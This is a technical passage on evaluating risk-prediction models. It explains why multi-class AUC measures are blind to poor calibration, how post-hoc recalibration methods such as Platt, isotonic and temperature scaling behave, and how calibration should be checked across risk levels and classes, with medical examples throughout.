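The second column of the table shows whether a measure must be 1 when the highest-probability rule makes no mistakes. The chance values are for $c$ classes.

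| Measure | 1 if every choice is right? | Value for guessing | Affected by class sizes? | Uses the order of classes? | Six patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | no | 1/2 | no | no | 0.917 |
| One-against-the-rest average | no | 1/2 | yes | no | 0.917 |
| Pooled AUC | no | 1/2 if classes are equal in size | yes | no | 0.931 |
| Polytomous discrimination index | no | 1/$c$ | no | no | 0.833 |
| AUCμ | yes | 1/2 | no | no | 0.958 |
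| Volume under the surface, ordered classes | no | 1/$c$! | no | yes | 0.750 |
| C index | no | 1/2 | yes | yes, but not distance | 0.917 |
| Ordinal C index | no | 1/2 | no | yes, but not distance | 0.917 |
| CPA | no | 1/2 | yes | yes, including distance | 0.938 |
| Giudici and colleagues' curve | no | 1/2 | yes | no | – |

(In their plot for the credit ratings, Giudici and colleagues give the value for guessing as 1/9. But if the scores are unrelated to the outcome, the true and false positive rates are equal at every threshold, so the area is 1/2.)

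The same six vectors give values from 0.750 to 0.958, so a published "multi-class AUC" of 0.90 means little unless the researchers say which version they used.

### Pulling every probability towards equality

A single change shows that all the measures in the table except the last are blind to bad probabilities. Take any model with $c$ classes, choose a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and replace each probability $p_k$ with

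$$p'_k = \lambda p_k + \frac{1-\lambda}{c}$$

This pulls every vector towards equal probabilities. With three classes and $\lambda = 0.25$, the vector (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.425, 0.30, 0.275), which still sums to 1. The measures don't change, for the following reasons:

- The same increasing change applies to every probability, so the largest probability in each vector is still the largest. The highest-probability rule therefore chooses the same class.
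- M, the one-against-the-rest average, the pooled AUC and the polytomous discrimination index depend only on which of two or more probabilities is larger. The change keeps every such comparison, including ties.
- AUCμ depends on the order of the gaps, and $p'_i - p'_j = \lambda(p_i - p_j)$. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same.
- The measures for ordered classes depend on the order of the expected severities. An expected severity of $E$ becomes $\lambda E + (1-\lambda)(c+1)/2$, which rises with $E$, so the order stays the same.

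If the original model was calibrated, the change makes it miscalibrated. Among patients whose original vector was (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), 10% have a severe illness, but the new model gives them a risk of 27.5%. The new probability for class $k$ is wrong by $(1-\lambda)(p_k - 1/c)$, which is zero only when the true probability is $1/c$. Lane describes three definitions of multi-class calibration, and the new model fails all of them, including the weakest, which concerns only the probability of the chosen class.

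Suppose a hospital monitors anyone whose predicted risk of severe illness is at least 25%. After this change, no patient can have a predicted risk below 25%, so the hospital would monitor everyone. The model's multi-class AUC would be the same as before, whichever of these measures the hospital used.

The probabilities can be much further off. If a model gives every case a probability of 1 for its true class, the probabilities are exactly right and all these measures are 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.40 and the other two get 0.30 each, but the measures and the accuracy are still 1.

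Pulling the vectors towards equality can change the order of the probability ratios, so ranking pairs by conditional risk needs a different change, which is to take the square root of every probability and divide each vector by its new sum. The ratio of any two probabilities becomes the square root of the old ratio, so the order of the ratios and the chosen class stay the same, even though (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.52, 0.28, 0.20).

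With two classes, pulling the probabilities towards equality moves every score closer to 50% without changing their order, so the ordinary AUC stays the same. The fault therefore comes from using only ranks, whatever the number of classes. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) expresses several measures as combinations of two-class comparisons: M, the one-against-the-rest average, the partial AUC (which covers only part of the ROC curve), and measures of the top few results in a ranking. When these combinations use only the order of the scores, no choice of weights can make them detect an error that preserves that order.

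The invariance that Hand and Till valued is still useful when an evaluator only wants to know whether a nearest-neighbour rule or a decision tree separates the classes better.

### Measures that use the size of the probabilities

A measure can react to bad probabilities only if it uses their size, but that is not enough. *Beyond ECE* (2026) objects that the AUC gives a correct ranking the same credit whether the model's confidence is 0.51 or 0.99. It proposes a confidence-weighted AUC for each class, in which pairs of cases with confident predictions count for more. If $w$ is the weight of a pair and $z$ is the points it earns, then

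$$\text{cwAUC} - \text{AUC} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\text{E}[w]}$$

The difference is positive when the model is more confident about the pairs it puts in the right order. Changing the probabilities changes the weights even if the order stays the same, so it can change the result.

If every pair is in the right order, $z$ is always 1 and the covariance is zero, so the confidence-weighted AUC is 1 whatever the weights are. A model that orders every pair correctly gets a perfect value even if its probabilities are 0.51 and 0.50. When the ranking is imperfect, exaggerating the probabilities can raise the value by moving weight onto the most confident pairs, if those are the ones the model orders best, so calibrated probabilities need not have the highest value.

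The curve proposed by Giudici and colleagues also depends on the size of the probabilities, through its weights. Suppose a model's probabilities for a common class average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and those for each of two rare classes average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The common class gets a weight of 67%. Pulling every vector towards equality with $\lambda = 0.25$ reduces that weight to 29%. If the model ranks the rare classes better than the common one, this shift can raise the area under the curve even though the probabilities have become worse. If every case's probability for its true class is higher than every probability the model gives to a wrong class, the area is 1 before and after the change.

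## Can good ranking be turned into good probabilities afterwards?

Good ranking can often be turned into good probabilities, which is the best argument for judging models by AUC. For a yes-or-no event, changing the scores without changing their order can turn bad probabilities into good ones, but it cannot improve the ranking. On this view, ranking is the harder part, and the probabilities can be corrected later. However, this correction requires cases with known outcomes from the population in which people will use the model.

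### Calibration loss and refinement loss

The Brier score is the sum of two parts. Take each group $k$ of $n_k$ cases that share a score $s_k$, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be the share of the group that has the event. The average squared error in the group is $(s_k-\bar{y}_k)^2 + \bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)$, so over all $n$ cases

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(s_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

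Perfect recalibration replaces every score with the observed frequency at that score, which removes the calibration loss and leaves the refinement loss unchanged. In the ten-person example, model P's Brier score of 0.168 is all calibration loss, so recalibration could bring it down to zero. Model R gives everyone the base rate, and its Brier score of 0.24 is all refinement loss, so recalibration could not lower it.

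The 1,000 people with true risks of 5%, 20% and 50% show why someone might prefer AUC to the Brier score. One model halves every risk. Another is calibrated but gives the top two groups the same risk, 27.5%. The halving model has the worse Brier score, 0.111 against 0.108, but the better AUC, 0.762 against 0.724. Recalibration would lower its Brier score to 0.102, so a developer who chose by AUC and then recalibrated would end up with the better model.

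Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this split in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. It covers any proper score, including log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The refinement loss is the lowest expected loss that any adjustment of the scores can reach, and the calibration loss is how far the current loss exceeds it. A developer can therefore estimate both by recalibrating a model and measuring its loss before and after.

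"Any adjustment" includes reversing the order of the predictions. If model P gave 0.20 to the four people with the event and 0.40 to the other six, its AUC would be 0, the worst possible, but its refinement loss would also be 0, the best possible. AUC and refinement loss can also rank two sensible models differently when their ROC curves cross. If the probabilities can be fixed later, that is a reason to measure what recalibration cannot fix, and AUC is only one way to do that.

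### Logistic recalibration

The simplest methods use the same equation as the calibration slope. The developer takes cases with known outcomes that were not used to build the model, converts their scores to log-odds, and finds the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed outcomes most likely. Every future score $s$ then gets new log-odds of $a + b\,\text{logit}(s)$. Machine learning researchers usually call this Platt scaling. As long as $b$ is positive, the scores stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

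For the halved scores of the 1,000 people, the best fit is $a = 1.18$ and $b = 1.14$. It turns 2.5%, 10% and 25% into 4.8%, 21.0% and 48.2%. These are slightly off because halving is not a straight line on the log-odds scale, but cut-offs at 15% and 30% again put everyone in the correct risk level.

Intercept recalibration is a cautious variant that fixes $b$ at 1 and fits only $a$. It suits scores that are consistently too high or consistently too low, like those of ADNEX.

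The gain from recalibration depends on how poorly calibrated the scores were. *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for in-hospital mortality* tested a model for patients with severe flare-ups of chronic lung disease on a new group and found a calibration slope of 0.883, a mild error. Logistic recalibration left the AUC at 0.817 and reduced the prediction error only slightly.

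With very few cases, the method can make the scores too extreme. Model P's scores separate the two groups perfectly among its ten people, so a larger $b$ always fits better and the new scores approach 1 and 0. Ten people are too few to justify that certainty. Berta and colleagues deal with a similar problem by mixing in a small share of equal probabilities, with weight $1/(N+1)$ for $N$ calibration cases. Here that would give 0.955 and 0.045.

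### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression does not assume a straight line. It looks for the new scores that fit the outcomes best, subject only to the rule that they never fall as the old scores rise. The usual procedure, pool adjacent violators, is easy to do by hand. Suppose six cases have these scores and outcomes:

| Old score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
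| Event? | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool the second and third | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool the fourth with them | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |

Each case starts with its own outcome as its score. Wherever a score is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the scores never decrease. Every final score is the observed frequency among the cases that share it, so the calibration error on these six cases is zero.

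The new scores contain ties that the old ones did not, and these ties raise the AUC from 7/9 to 8/9. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, so the AUC on the calibration cases cannot fall.

AUC can fall on later cases. If a new patient with the event scores 0.5 and a new patient without it scores 0.2, both now get ⅓, so the pair counts for half a point instead of a full point. The effect of ties can be small. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) replaced scores with their percentiles in a reference sample, which also created some ties, and no AUC moved by more than about 0.0005. Strictly increasing versions of the same change left all 140 AUCs unchanged.

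A bigger drawback is that the method needs more data than Platt scaling, and Darmon and colleagues recommend it only when a larger labelled sample is available. Six cases are far too few to justify telling anyone that their risk is 0 or 100%.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single setting, the temperature $T$, and works with any number of classes. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and divides by the new total:

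$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_l p_l^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together and one below 1 pushes them apart. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration cases.

With two classes, temperature scaling is logistic recalibration with $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$, so the AUC stays the same. But it never moves a score across 50%, so it cannot correct a model like P, whose scores are all below 50%.

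With three or more classes, the largest probability in each vector stays the largest, so accuracy does not change. The order of the cases can change, because each new probability depends on the whole vector. At $T = 0.5$, the vector (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) keeps its 0.50 for class 1, while (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) goes from 0.48 to 0.63. One case from each class is enough to show the effect on Hand and Till's M:

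| Actual class | Original vector | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | (0.500, 0.500, 0.000) |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | (0.015, 0.970, 0.015) |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) | (0.630, 0.185, 0.185) |

M is 1 for the original vectors. After recalibration, the member of class 3 has a higher probability of class 1 than the member of class 1 does, and M drops to 0.833. M can also rise, since a temperature of 2 would turn the second set of vectors back into the first. Recalibration alone could therefore change the order of models compared by M. Ranking the members of each pair of classes by conditional risk avoids this.

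The reordering also matters outside evaluation, for example in networks that stop computing once their highest class probability is large enough. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025), three images rank A, B, C by that probability, but the order becomes B, A, C at a temperature of 0.3 and A, C, B at a temperature of 3.

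Methods with more settings can correct more complicated errors. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling lets every class's new score depend on all the old ones. On a 200-class image task, Kubaty and colleagues found that temperature and vector scaling both cut the ECE from 0.13 to 0.02, while matrix scaling raised it to 0.19 and made the network less accurate. With 200 classes, matrix scaling has about 40,000 settings to fit. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports that matrix scaling's results vary widely with the number of classes and calibration cases, and that penalising large values of the settings makes it reliable.

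Even temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter, can worsen calibration when there is little miscalibration to correct. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), it raised one image model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.035 to 0.043, while the AUC of the model's uncertainty scores stayed at 0.722.

### Training for ranking first

Berta and colleagues propose in a 2025 paper that developers ignore calibration during training and deal with it at the end. Neural networks usually pass through the training data many times, and developers keep the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. Berta and colleagues found that calibration loss and refinement loss usually reach their lowest points at different times, so the version with the lowest total loss is best for neither. They recommend keeping the version with the lowest validation loss measured *after*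 temperature scaling.

They tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and applied temperature scaling to the final network in every case. The log loss on test images fell from 1.015 to 0.983 for one network and from 0.798 to 0.771 for a larger one, while accuracy hardly changed. On images of house numbers there was almost no gain. They also tried it on 196 tabular data sets, where the advantage was clear only in sets with about 10,000 cases or more, and results on smaller sets were noisy.

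These gains of about 3% are modest, but they support the idea that developers can safely leave calibration until last. They give weaker support for using AUC to choose between versions of a model. When the researchers did this, one of their networks ended up with a worse log loss than if they had chosen by log loss. A version that orders slightly more pairs correctly may still hold less information about the risks that matter.

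Other work also found that ranking is harder to fix than calibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studies models that decline to answer when unsure. Temperature scaling lowered their expected calibration error (ECE), but only methods that changed the ranking brought them closer to declining the right cases.

### How many new outcomes a repair needs

All of this assumes that the calibration cases resemble the people the model will score later. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. The researchers built a score from 14 answers in a 2015 survey of US high school students to estimate whether a student had attempted suicide in the past year, and applied it unchanged to four later surveys up to 2023. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860,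 but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

The researchers then drew samples of the new answers and used them to recalibrate the score. They called a result closely calibrated if the calibration intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. Intercept recalibration met this standard in 76–88% of repetitions with 1,000 students and in 92–100% with 2,000. About one student in ten reported an attempt, so 1,000 students means roughly 100 events, and a rarer event would need many more people.

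Rebuilding the whole model on the new data worked less well when data were scarce. With 250 students, it lowered the median AUC by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration did better in all 50 repetitions. This is good evidence for the defence of AUC, because the old ranking was worth keeping and changing only the intercept corrected most of the error in the probabilities. But the survey asked about the past year, so the outcomes were available immediately. The developer of a ten-year heart risk model has to wait ten years for them, and by then treatment may have changed.

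### When the base rate changes

A shortcut needs no individual outcomes. If the base rate was $b$ where the model was calibrated and is $b'$ in the new place, Flores and colleagues give an adjustment that amounts to

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose the base rate falls from 14% to 7%. Scores of 5%, 20% and 50% become 2.4%, 10.4% and 31.6%.

The formula is right only if people with the event look the same in both places, and so do people without it. This assumption is reasonable when a disease is less common in one town, but wrong when the towns have different mixes of people. For example, a second town might have the same three risk groups but with 400, 400 and 200 people in them. Its base rate is 20%, and the original scores are still exactly right, but the adjustment would raise the top group's score from 50% to 61%. The base rate alone does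 not show which kind of change has happened, so the evaluator needs some outcomes from the new population to check.

Changes that an intercept adjustment can fix seem to be common. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used records from intensive care units in Silesia between 2010 and 2020, and found that the links between many individual risk factors and death shifted over the decade. Yet on later patients the model maintained its discrimination and its calibration slopes stayed near 1. Its main fault was predicting too many deaths in the last fifth of the period. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* also found intercept recalibration simple and consistent across periods and regions.

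A single recalibration may not last, though. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes three models of risk after surgery that were followed from 2014 to 2023 and updated whenever monitoring showed that their calibration had worsened. The model for deaths needed two recalibrations, the one for pneumonia four and the one for readmissions six. The updates kept the first two models calibrated but did not restore their lost accuracy. Ranking can also get worse over time. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built models that predict whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection. The AUC was about 0.04 lower on average when they tested the models on later patients instead of patients from the same period, and recalibration cannot reverse that loss.

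Larger changes can defeat recalibration altogether. The evidence here comes from image models, where researchers can control the change:

| Study | Change after calibration | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), first data set | none | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Same data set | unfamiliar subtypes of the same classes | 21.7% | 17.8% |
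| Second data set | unfamiliar subtypes of the same classes | 19.3% | 8.3% |
| *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), satellite images | heavy cloud | 40.0% | 40.3% |

On the first data set, a developer who checked only familiar subtypes would have reported an ECE of 1.4%, but the error on unfamiliar subtypes was more than ten times as large. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that under severe changes in the data, recalibrated models can be worse calibrated than the original models. These tests are harsher than moving a medical score from one hospital to another, but they show that recalibration works on new cases only to the extent that they resemble the cases used to recalibrate.

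### Groups that need different repairs

A single recalibration gives everyone with the same score the same new score. If that score corresponds to different risks in two groups, as with Black and white women scored by PATTERN, no single change can be right for both. In the intensive care example from Flores and colleagues, the probabilities were almost perfect for Caucasian patients, so a correction large enough to help African American patients would make them less accurate.

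The alternative is a separate fit for each group. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) uses logistic recalibration for each diagnosis. Each fit needs outcomes from its own group, and small groups have few.

Recalibrating each group separately can also change the AUC of the whole population. The order within each group stays the same, but people in one group can move past people in another. This can change which model looks best. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* reports 239 comparisons in which one model had the higher AUC on every task. In 66 of these, the winner could still lose when the researchers pooled the tasks. Once they had aligned the scores separately for each task, no winner lost. The pooled AUC therefore depends partly on whether scores mean the same thing in different groups, which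 recalibration can change.

### Repairs that nobody makes

The defence of AUC also assumes that someone will recalibrate the model, but readers of a paper that reports only the AUC can't tell whether recalibration is needed. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports both AUC and calibration for a thyroid cancer model tested on patients from a different area. The AUC was nearly 0.90, but only 61% as many patients had the event as the model predicted. The calibration slope was 0.304, so on the log-odds scale the real differences in risk between patients were less than a third of the predicted ones. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a systematic review of models for people with type 2 diabetes, found that calibration results were too inconsistent to combine and that miscalibration was frequent where researchers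 had checked for it.

Anyone who recalibrates a model has to test the result on fresh cases. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues fitted several corrections to their antibiotic models on validation data, then picked the one with the lowest ECE on the test set and reported that ECE. As they acknowledge, this uses the test set twice, so the reported ECE is probably too low. They call for independent calibration before any clinical use.

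## How should fit be checked when there are several levels or classes?

With several risk levels, an evaluator should compare scores with outcomes in each level, then look closely at the scores around each cut-off. With several outcome classes the check is harder, because a model can give an accurate probability for the class it ranks highest and inaccurate probabilities for the rest.

### One event, several risk levels

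The simplest report has a row for each level. Here it is for the 1,000 people whose scores were half what they should have been, with cut-offs at 15% and 30%:

| Level | People | Events | Average score | Observed risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 90 | 5% | 10% | 8–12% |
| Medium | 100 | 50 | 25% | 50% | 40–60% |
| High | 0 | – | – | – | – |

Both average scores are well outside the intervals, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The table has to include the average score because the low level's observed risk is within that level's limits, so comparing the risk with the limits alone would not reveal the poor fit there.

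The intervals matter just as much. In the model that was wrong only about the top group, the medium level held 400 people with an average score of 21% and an observed risk of 27.5%. The interval around the observed risk runs from 23% to 32%, which just excludes 21%. With only 40 people, it would run from 16% to 43%, which includes 21%, so the error would go unnoticed.

Errors within a level can also cancel out, so the table needs a calibration plot beside it. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve to the usual ten groups, because people with very different scores can share a group and the plot changes with the grouping. A smoother estimates the observed frequency at each score from cases with similar scores. They also recommend showing the curve's uncertainty, for example with 95% confidence intervals.

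The curve matters most near each cut-off. People who score just under 30% should have a true risk under 30%, but in the model that was wrong about the top group, the 100 people who scored 25% had a true risk of at least 30%.

Doctors may not agree on a cut-off. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced cut-offs from 5% to 40%. Flores and colleagues argue that a model may need to be calibrated only within such a range. That seems right if the score is used only to make the decision, but not if patients also hear their score.

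Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. But that total doesn't show whether a small level has enough people to check, such as PATTERN's high level for violent reoffending, which has about 56 women. They also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an old check that reduces calibration to a p-value. The test can pass a poor model in a small study and fail a model over a trivial error in a huge one.

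### Does the error change any decisions?

A calibration plot shows how wrong the scores are, but not whether the errors matter. Evaluators can check this with net benefit, which weighs people rightly treated against people treated unnecessarily. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit at each cut-off, alongside that of treating everyone and treating no one. A model is worth using at a given cut-off only if its net benefit is higher than both.

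The table gives four points on the decision curves for the 1,000 people, as net benefit per 1,000. Treating no one always gives 0.

| Cut-off | Correct scores | Halved scores | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 84.8 | 84.8 | 65.2 |
| 15% | 58.8 | 41.2 | −11.8 |
| 22% | 35.9 | 35.9 | −102.6 |
| 30% | 28.6 | 0 | −228.6 |

Halving the scores does no harm at cut-offs of 8% or 22%, because the same people are still above the cut-off. At 15%, it loses the equivalent of 17.6 true cases. Evaluators can also express differences between models as true cases. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), which compares decision curves with cost curves, equates a rise of 0.01 in net benefit with one more true positive per 100 people and no extra false positives.

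A clear calibration error can make little difference to net benefit, as it did for ADNEX. The model's scores were too low, and logistic recalibration brought the ratio of observed to expected cancers from 1.23 to 1.00. The AUC stayed at 0.911. Net benefit at the 10% cut-off rose only from 0.443 to 0.444, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman the more extensive surgery. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that the recalibrated model flags about 118 more women, of whom about 13 (11%) have a malignant tumour. Because 11% is close to the cut-off, the expected benefits and harms of more extensive surgery nearly balance for these women.

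Van Calster and colleagues accept expected cost as an alternative to net benefit, but it cannot show whether a model is well fitted. It is calculated at whichever cut-off is best in the data, so it stays the same when the predicted risks change but their ranking does not. For ADNEX, it was 0.355 both before and after recalibration, although the best cut-off moved from 6% to 15%. That shift matters to a doctor who keeps using a 10% cut-off.

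When each risk level leads to a different treatment, the evaluator should read the curve separately at each cut-off. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) extends the idea to models that inform a range of decisions, using heart disease prevention as its example.

### Three strengths of multi-class calibration

With three or more outcome classes, there are three different things an evaluator could mean by calling a model calibrated. For a probability vector $p$:

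- **Top class:** among cases whose highest probability is $q$, the model's chosen class is right in a share $q$ of them.
- **Each class:** for every class $k$, among cases with $p_k = q$, a share $q$ belong to class $k$.
- **Whole vector:** among cases that get the same vector, the shares in all the classes match it.

Machine learning papers usually report the top-class check, which is easy to pass. Suppose a model gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to 100 cases, of which 60, 10 and 30 fall in the three classes. The model passes because the first class is right 60% of the time, matching its predicted probability. But the third class is three times as common as predicted. If that class is a cancer and the other two are harmless, the error is serious.

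The check also pools different predicted classes. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the model is right 70% of the time when it picks class 1 with 60% confidence, and 50% of the time when it picks class 2 with the same confidence. Its average accuracy is 60%, so the model passes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) shows that the confidence of a model that passes can be badly wrong for every class it predicts, which is a good reason to check each predicted class separately.

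A model can pass the check on each class and still get every vector wrong. Four equally common predictions are enough:

| Prediction | Stated probabilities | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| B | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) |
| C | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) |
| D | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) |

The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 in predictions A and B. Class 1 occurs 20% of the time in one and never in the other, which averages 10%. The errors also cancel where class 1 is given 0.2, and at both probability values for class 2, while the probability for class 3 is correct in every prediction. The check on the top class passes too. In the three predictions where the highest probability is 0.5, the chosen class is right 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, which averages 50%.

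This can reverse a decision. Suppose a drug does 2 units of good to a patient in class 1, 1 unit of harm to a patient in class 2, and nothing to a patient in class 3. According to the stated probabilities, only patients with prediction C should get it, with an expected gain of 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. In fact, they lose 0.2 on average, while patients with prediction A or D, who would go untreated, would have gained 0.2 on average.

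A decision that depends on one class's probability needs only that class to be calibrated, but one that weighs several classes against each other needs the whole probability vector to be calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car whose model gives a 90% probability that the road is empty. Whether the other 10% is for a person or an animal may change what the car should do, but a check of only the top class treats the two cases alike. Lane makes the same point about unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

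If a model's whole probability vector is calibrated, the model is also calibrated for each class and for the top predicted class. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (not the cybersecurity paper with the same short title) notes that in rare cases a model is calibrated for each class but not for the top predicted class, so an evaluator who cares about both should check both.

### Why the whole vector is hard to check

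To check a vector of predicted probabilities, an evaluator needs enough cases that got that vector or one close to it. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible vectors with three classes, 1,001 with five and 92,378 with ten. At 100 cases per vector, ten classes would require more than nine million cases. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed to tell a perfectly calibrated model from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* puts the practical limit at four or five classes.

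Merging classes is one way round this. If the whole vector of predicted probabilities is calibrated, so is the total probability of any group of classes. An evaluator can therefore choose the groups that matter for a decision, such as "needs surgery" and "does not". Vaicenavicius and colleagues did this with a ten-class image task, merging the classes into three groups. They plotted the results on a triangle, with an arrow from each average prediction to the observed frequencies.

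A calibration plot can also use the whole vector of probabilities. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Van Hoorde and colleagues proposed in 2014 for unordered classes. A flexible regression predicts the actual class from all of a case's probabilities, and each class then has a plot of the regression's estimate against the stated probability. Two patients with the same stated probability can have different estimates, so the points form a cloud. In the four-row example, the cases with a stated 30% for class 2 would appear at 20% and 40%. Their average is on the diagonal, but the vertical spread shows the error.

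### When the classes have an order

With outcomes such as low, medium and high severity, the cumulative probabilities ("at least medium" and "high") can be checked with the ordinary calibration plot, intercept and slope, because each is the probability of a yes-or-no event. The probability of "at least medium" is 1 minus the probability of low, so with three classes these checks cover low and high but not medium.

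Edlinger and colleagues found that poor fit tends to show up in the middle outcome class. They simulated 200,000 patients at a time and fitted several kinds of regression. The usual regression for ordered outcomes assumes proportional odds, meaning that a risk factor multiplies the odds of "at least medium" and the odds of "high" by the same amount. Multinomial regression ignores the order and does not make this assumption. The table shows the calibration slopes (ideally 1) when the three classes were equally common.

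| How the data arose | Model fitted | Slope, "at least medium" | Slope, "high" | Slope, medium alone | Ordinal C index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | Proportional odds | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.741 |
| Multinomial | Multinomial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.741 |
| Proportional odds | Multinomial | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.38 | 0.740 |
| Proportional odds | Proportional odds | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.740 |

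The wrong model looks fine on both cumulative checks and has the same ordinal C index as the right one (the average of the pairwise AUCs for ordered classes). The problem appears only when the medium class is checked on its own. In one harsher simulation, the calibration slope for that class was negative, so patients with a higher predicted risk of being in it were less likely to be in it.

Even good slopes did not guarantee accurate individual risks. In another simulation, a compromise model had slopes of 1.00 throughout, but its risks were typically off by about six percentage points. The errors averaged out among patients with similar predictions.

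The same thing happened with real patients. Edlinger and colleagues fitted six models to data from 4,888 people in Innsbruck with suspected coronary artery disease, using five categories from no disease to disease in three vessels. All six models had an ordinal C index of 0.693 or 0.694, but the predicted risks for individual patients varied strongly between models, most for the second-mildest category.

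They generally recommend multinomial regression, even for ordered outcomes, because wrongly assuming proportional odds did more harm than wrongly ignoring the order. Small samples are an exception, since the multinomial model did worse on new cases than the simpler models when it was fitted to only 100 patients. They recommend checking the fit for each category if each has its own treatment. If the only decision depends on whether the outcome is likely enough to be, say, at least medium, they recommend checking that cumulative probability.

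### The trouble with ECE

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common single-number measure of fit, but a constant prediction can score a perfect 0, as model R's did. ECE is therefore not strictly proper, although Van Calster and colleagues list it as such.

ECE also depends on sample size. Suppose everyone's true risk is 50%, the model predicts 50% for everyone, and the evaluator divides 200 cases into ten groups of 20. By chance alone, each group's observed rate will differ from 50% by about 9 percentage points on average, so the expected ECE is about 0.09. With 2,000 cases in ten groups, it is about 0.03. After recalibration, ADNEX had an ECE of 0.017, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.050. The estimate falls outside the interval because resampling the patients adds noise, which raises ECE.

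Wide groups lower the estimated calibration error, because overestimates and underestimates of risk cancel inside them. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) cites a proof that, however the groups are drawn, the grouped estimate is off by at least 0.49 for some model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number of groups affects the ECE more in some cases than in others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 how confident it was in its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that the ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 groups. The model's confidence was nearly always one of a few round numbers, such as 95 or 100, so small shifts in the boundaries moved many answers at once. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared ways to recalibrate models that label every pixel of an image, and found that going from 20 to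 50 groups barely changed the ECE for most methods and left their order the same.

### Proposals to replace it

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, drop the groups. They sort the cases by score and multiply each case's error by its neighbour's:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - s_i)(y_{i+1} - s_{i+1})$$

If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average zero. If scores in some range are all too low, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, so their products are positive on average. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and with enough data it approaches that error unless the error varies sharply from one score to the next. For the 1,000 people with halved scores, the squared error is about 0.0096. If their scores were correct, chance would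 typically move rankECE about 0.004 from zero, so it would usually detect the halving. RankECE works only for yes-or-no events.

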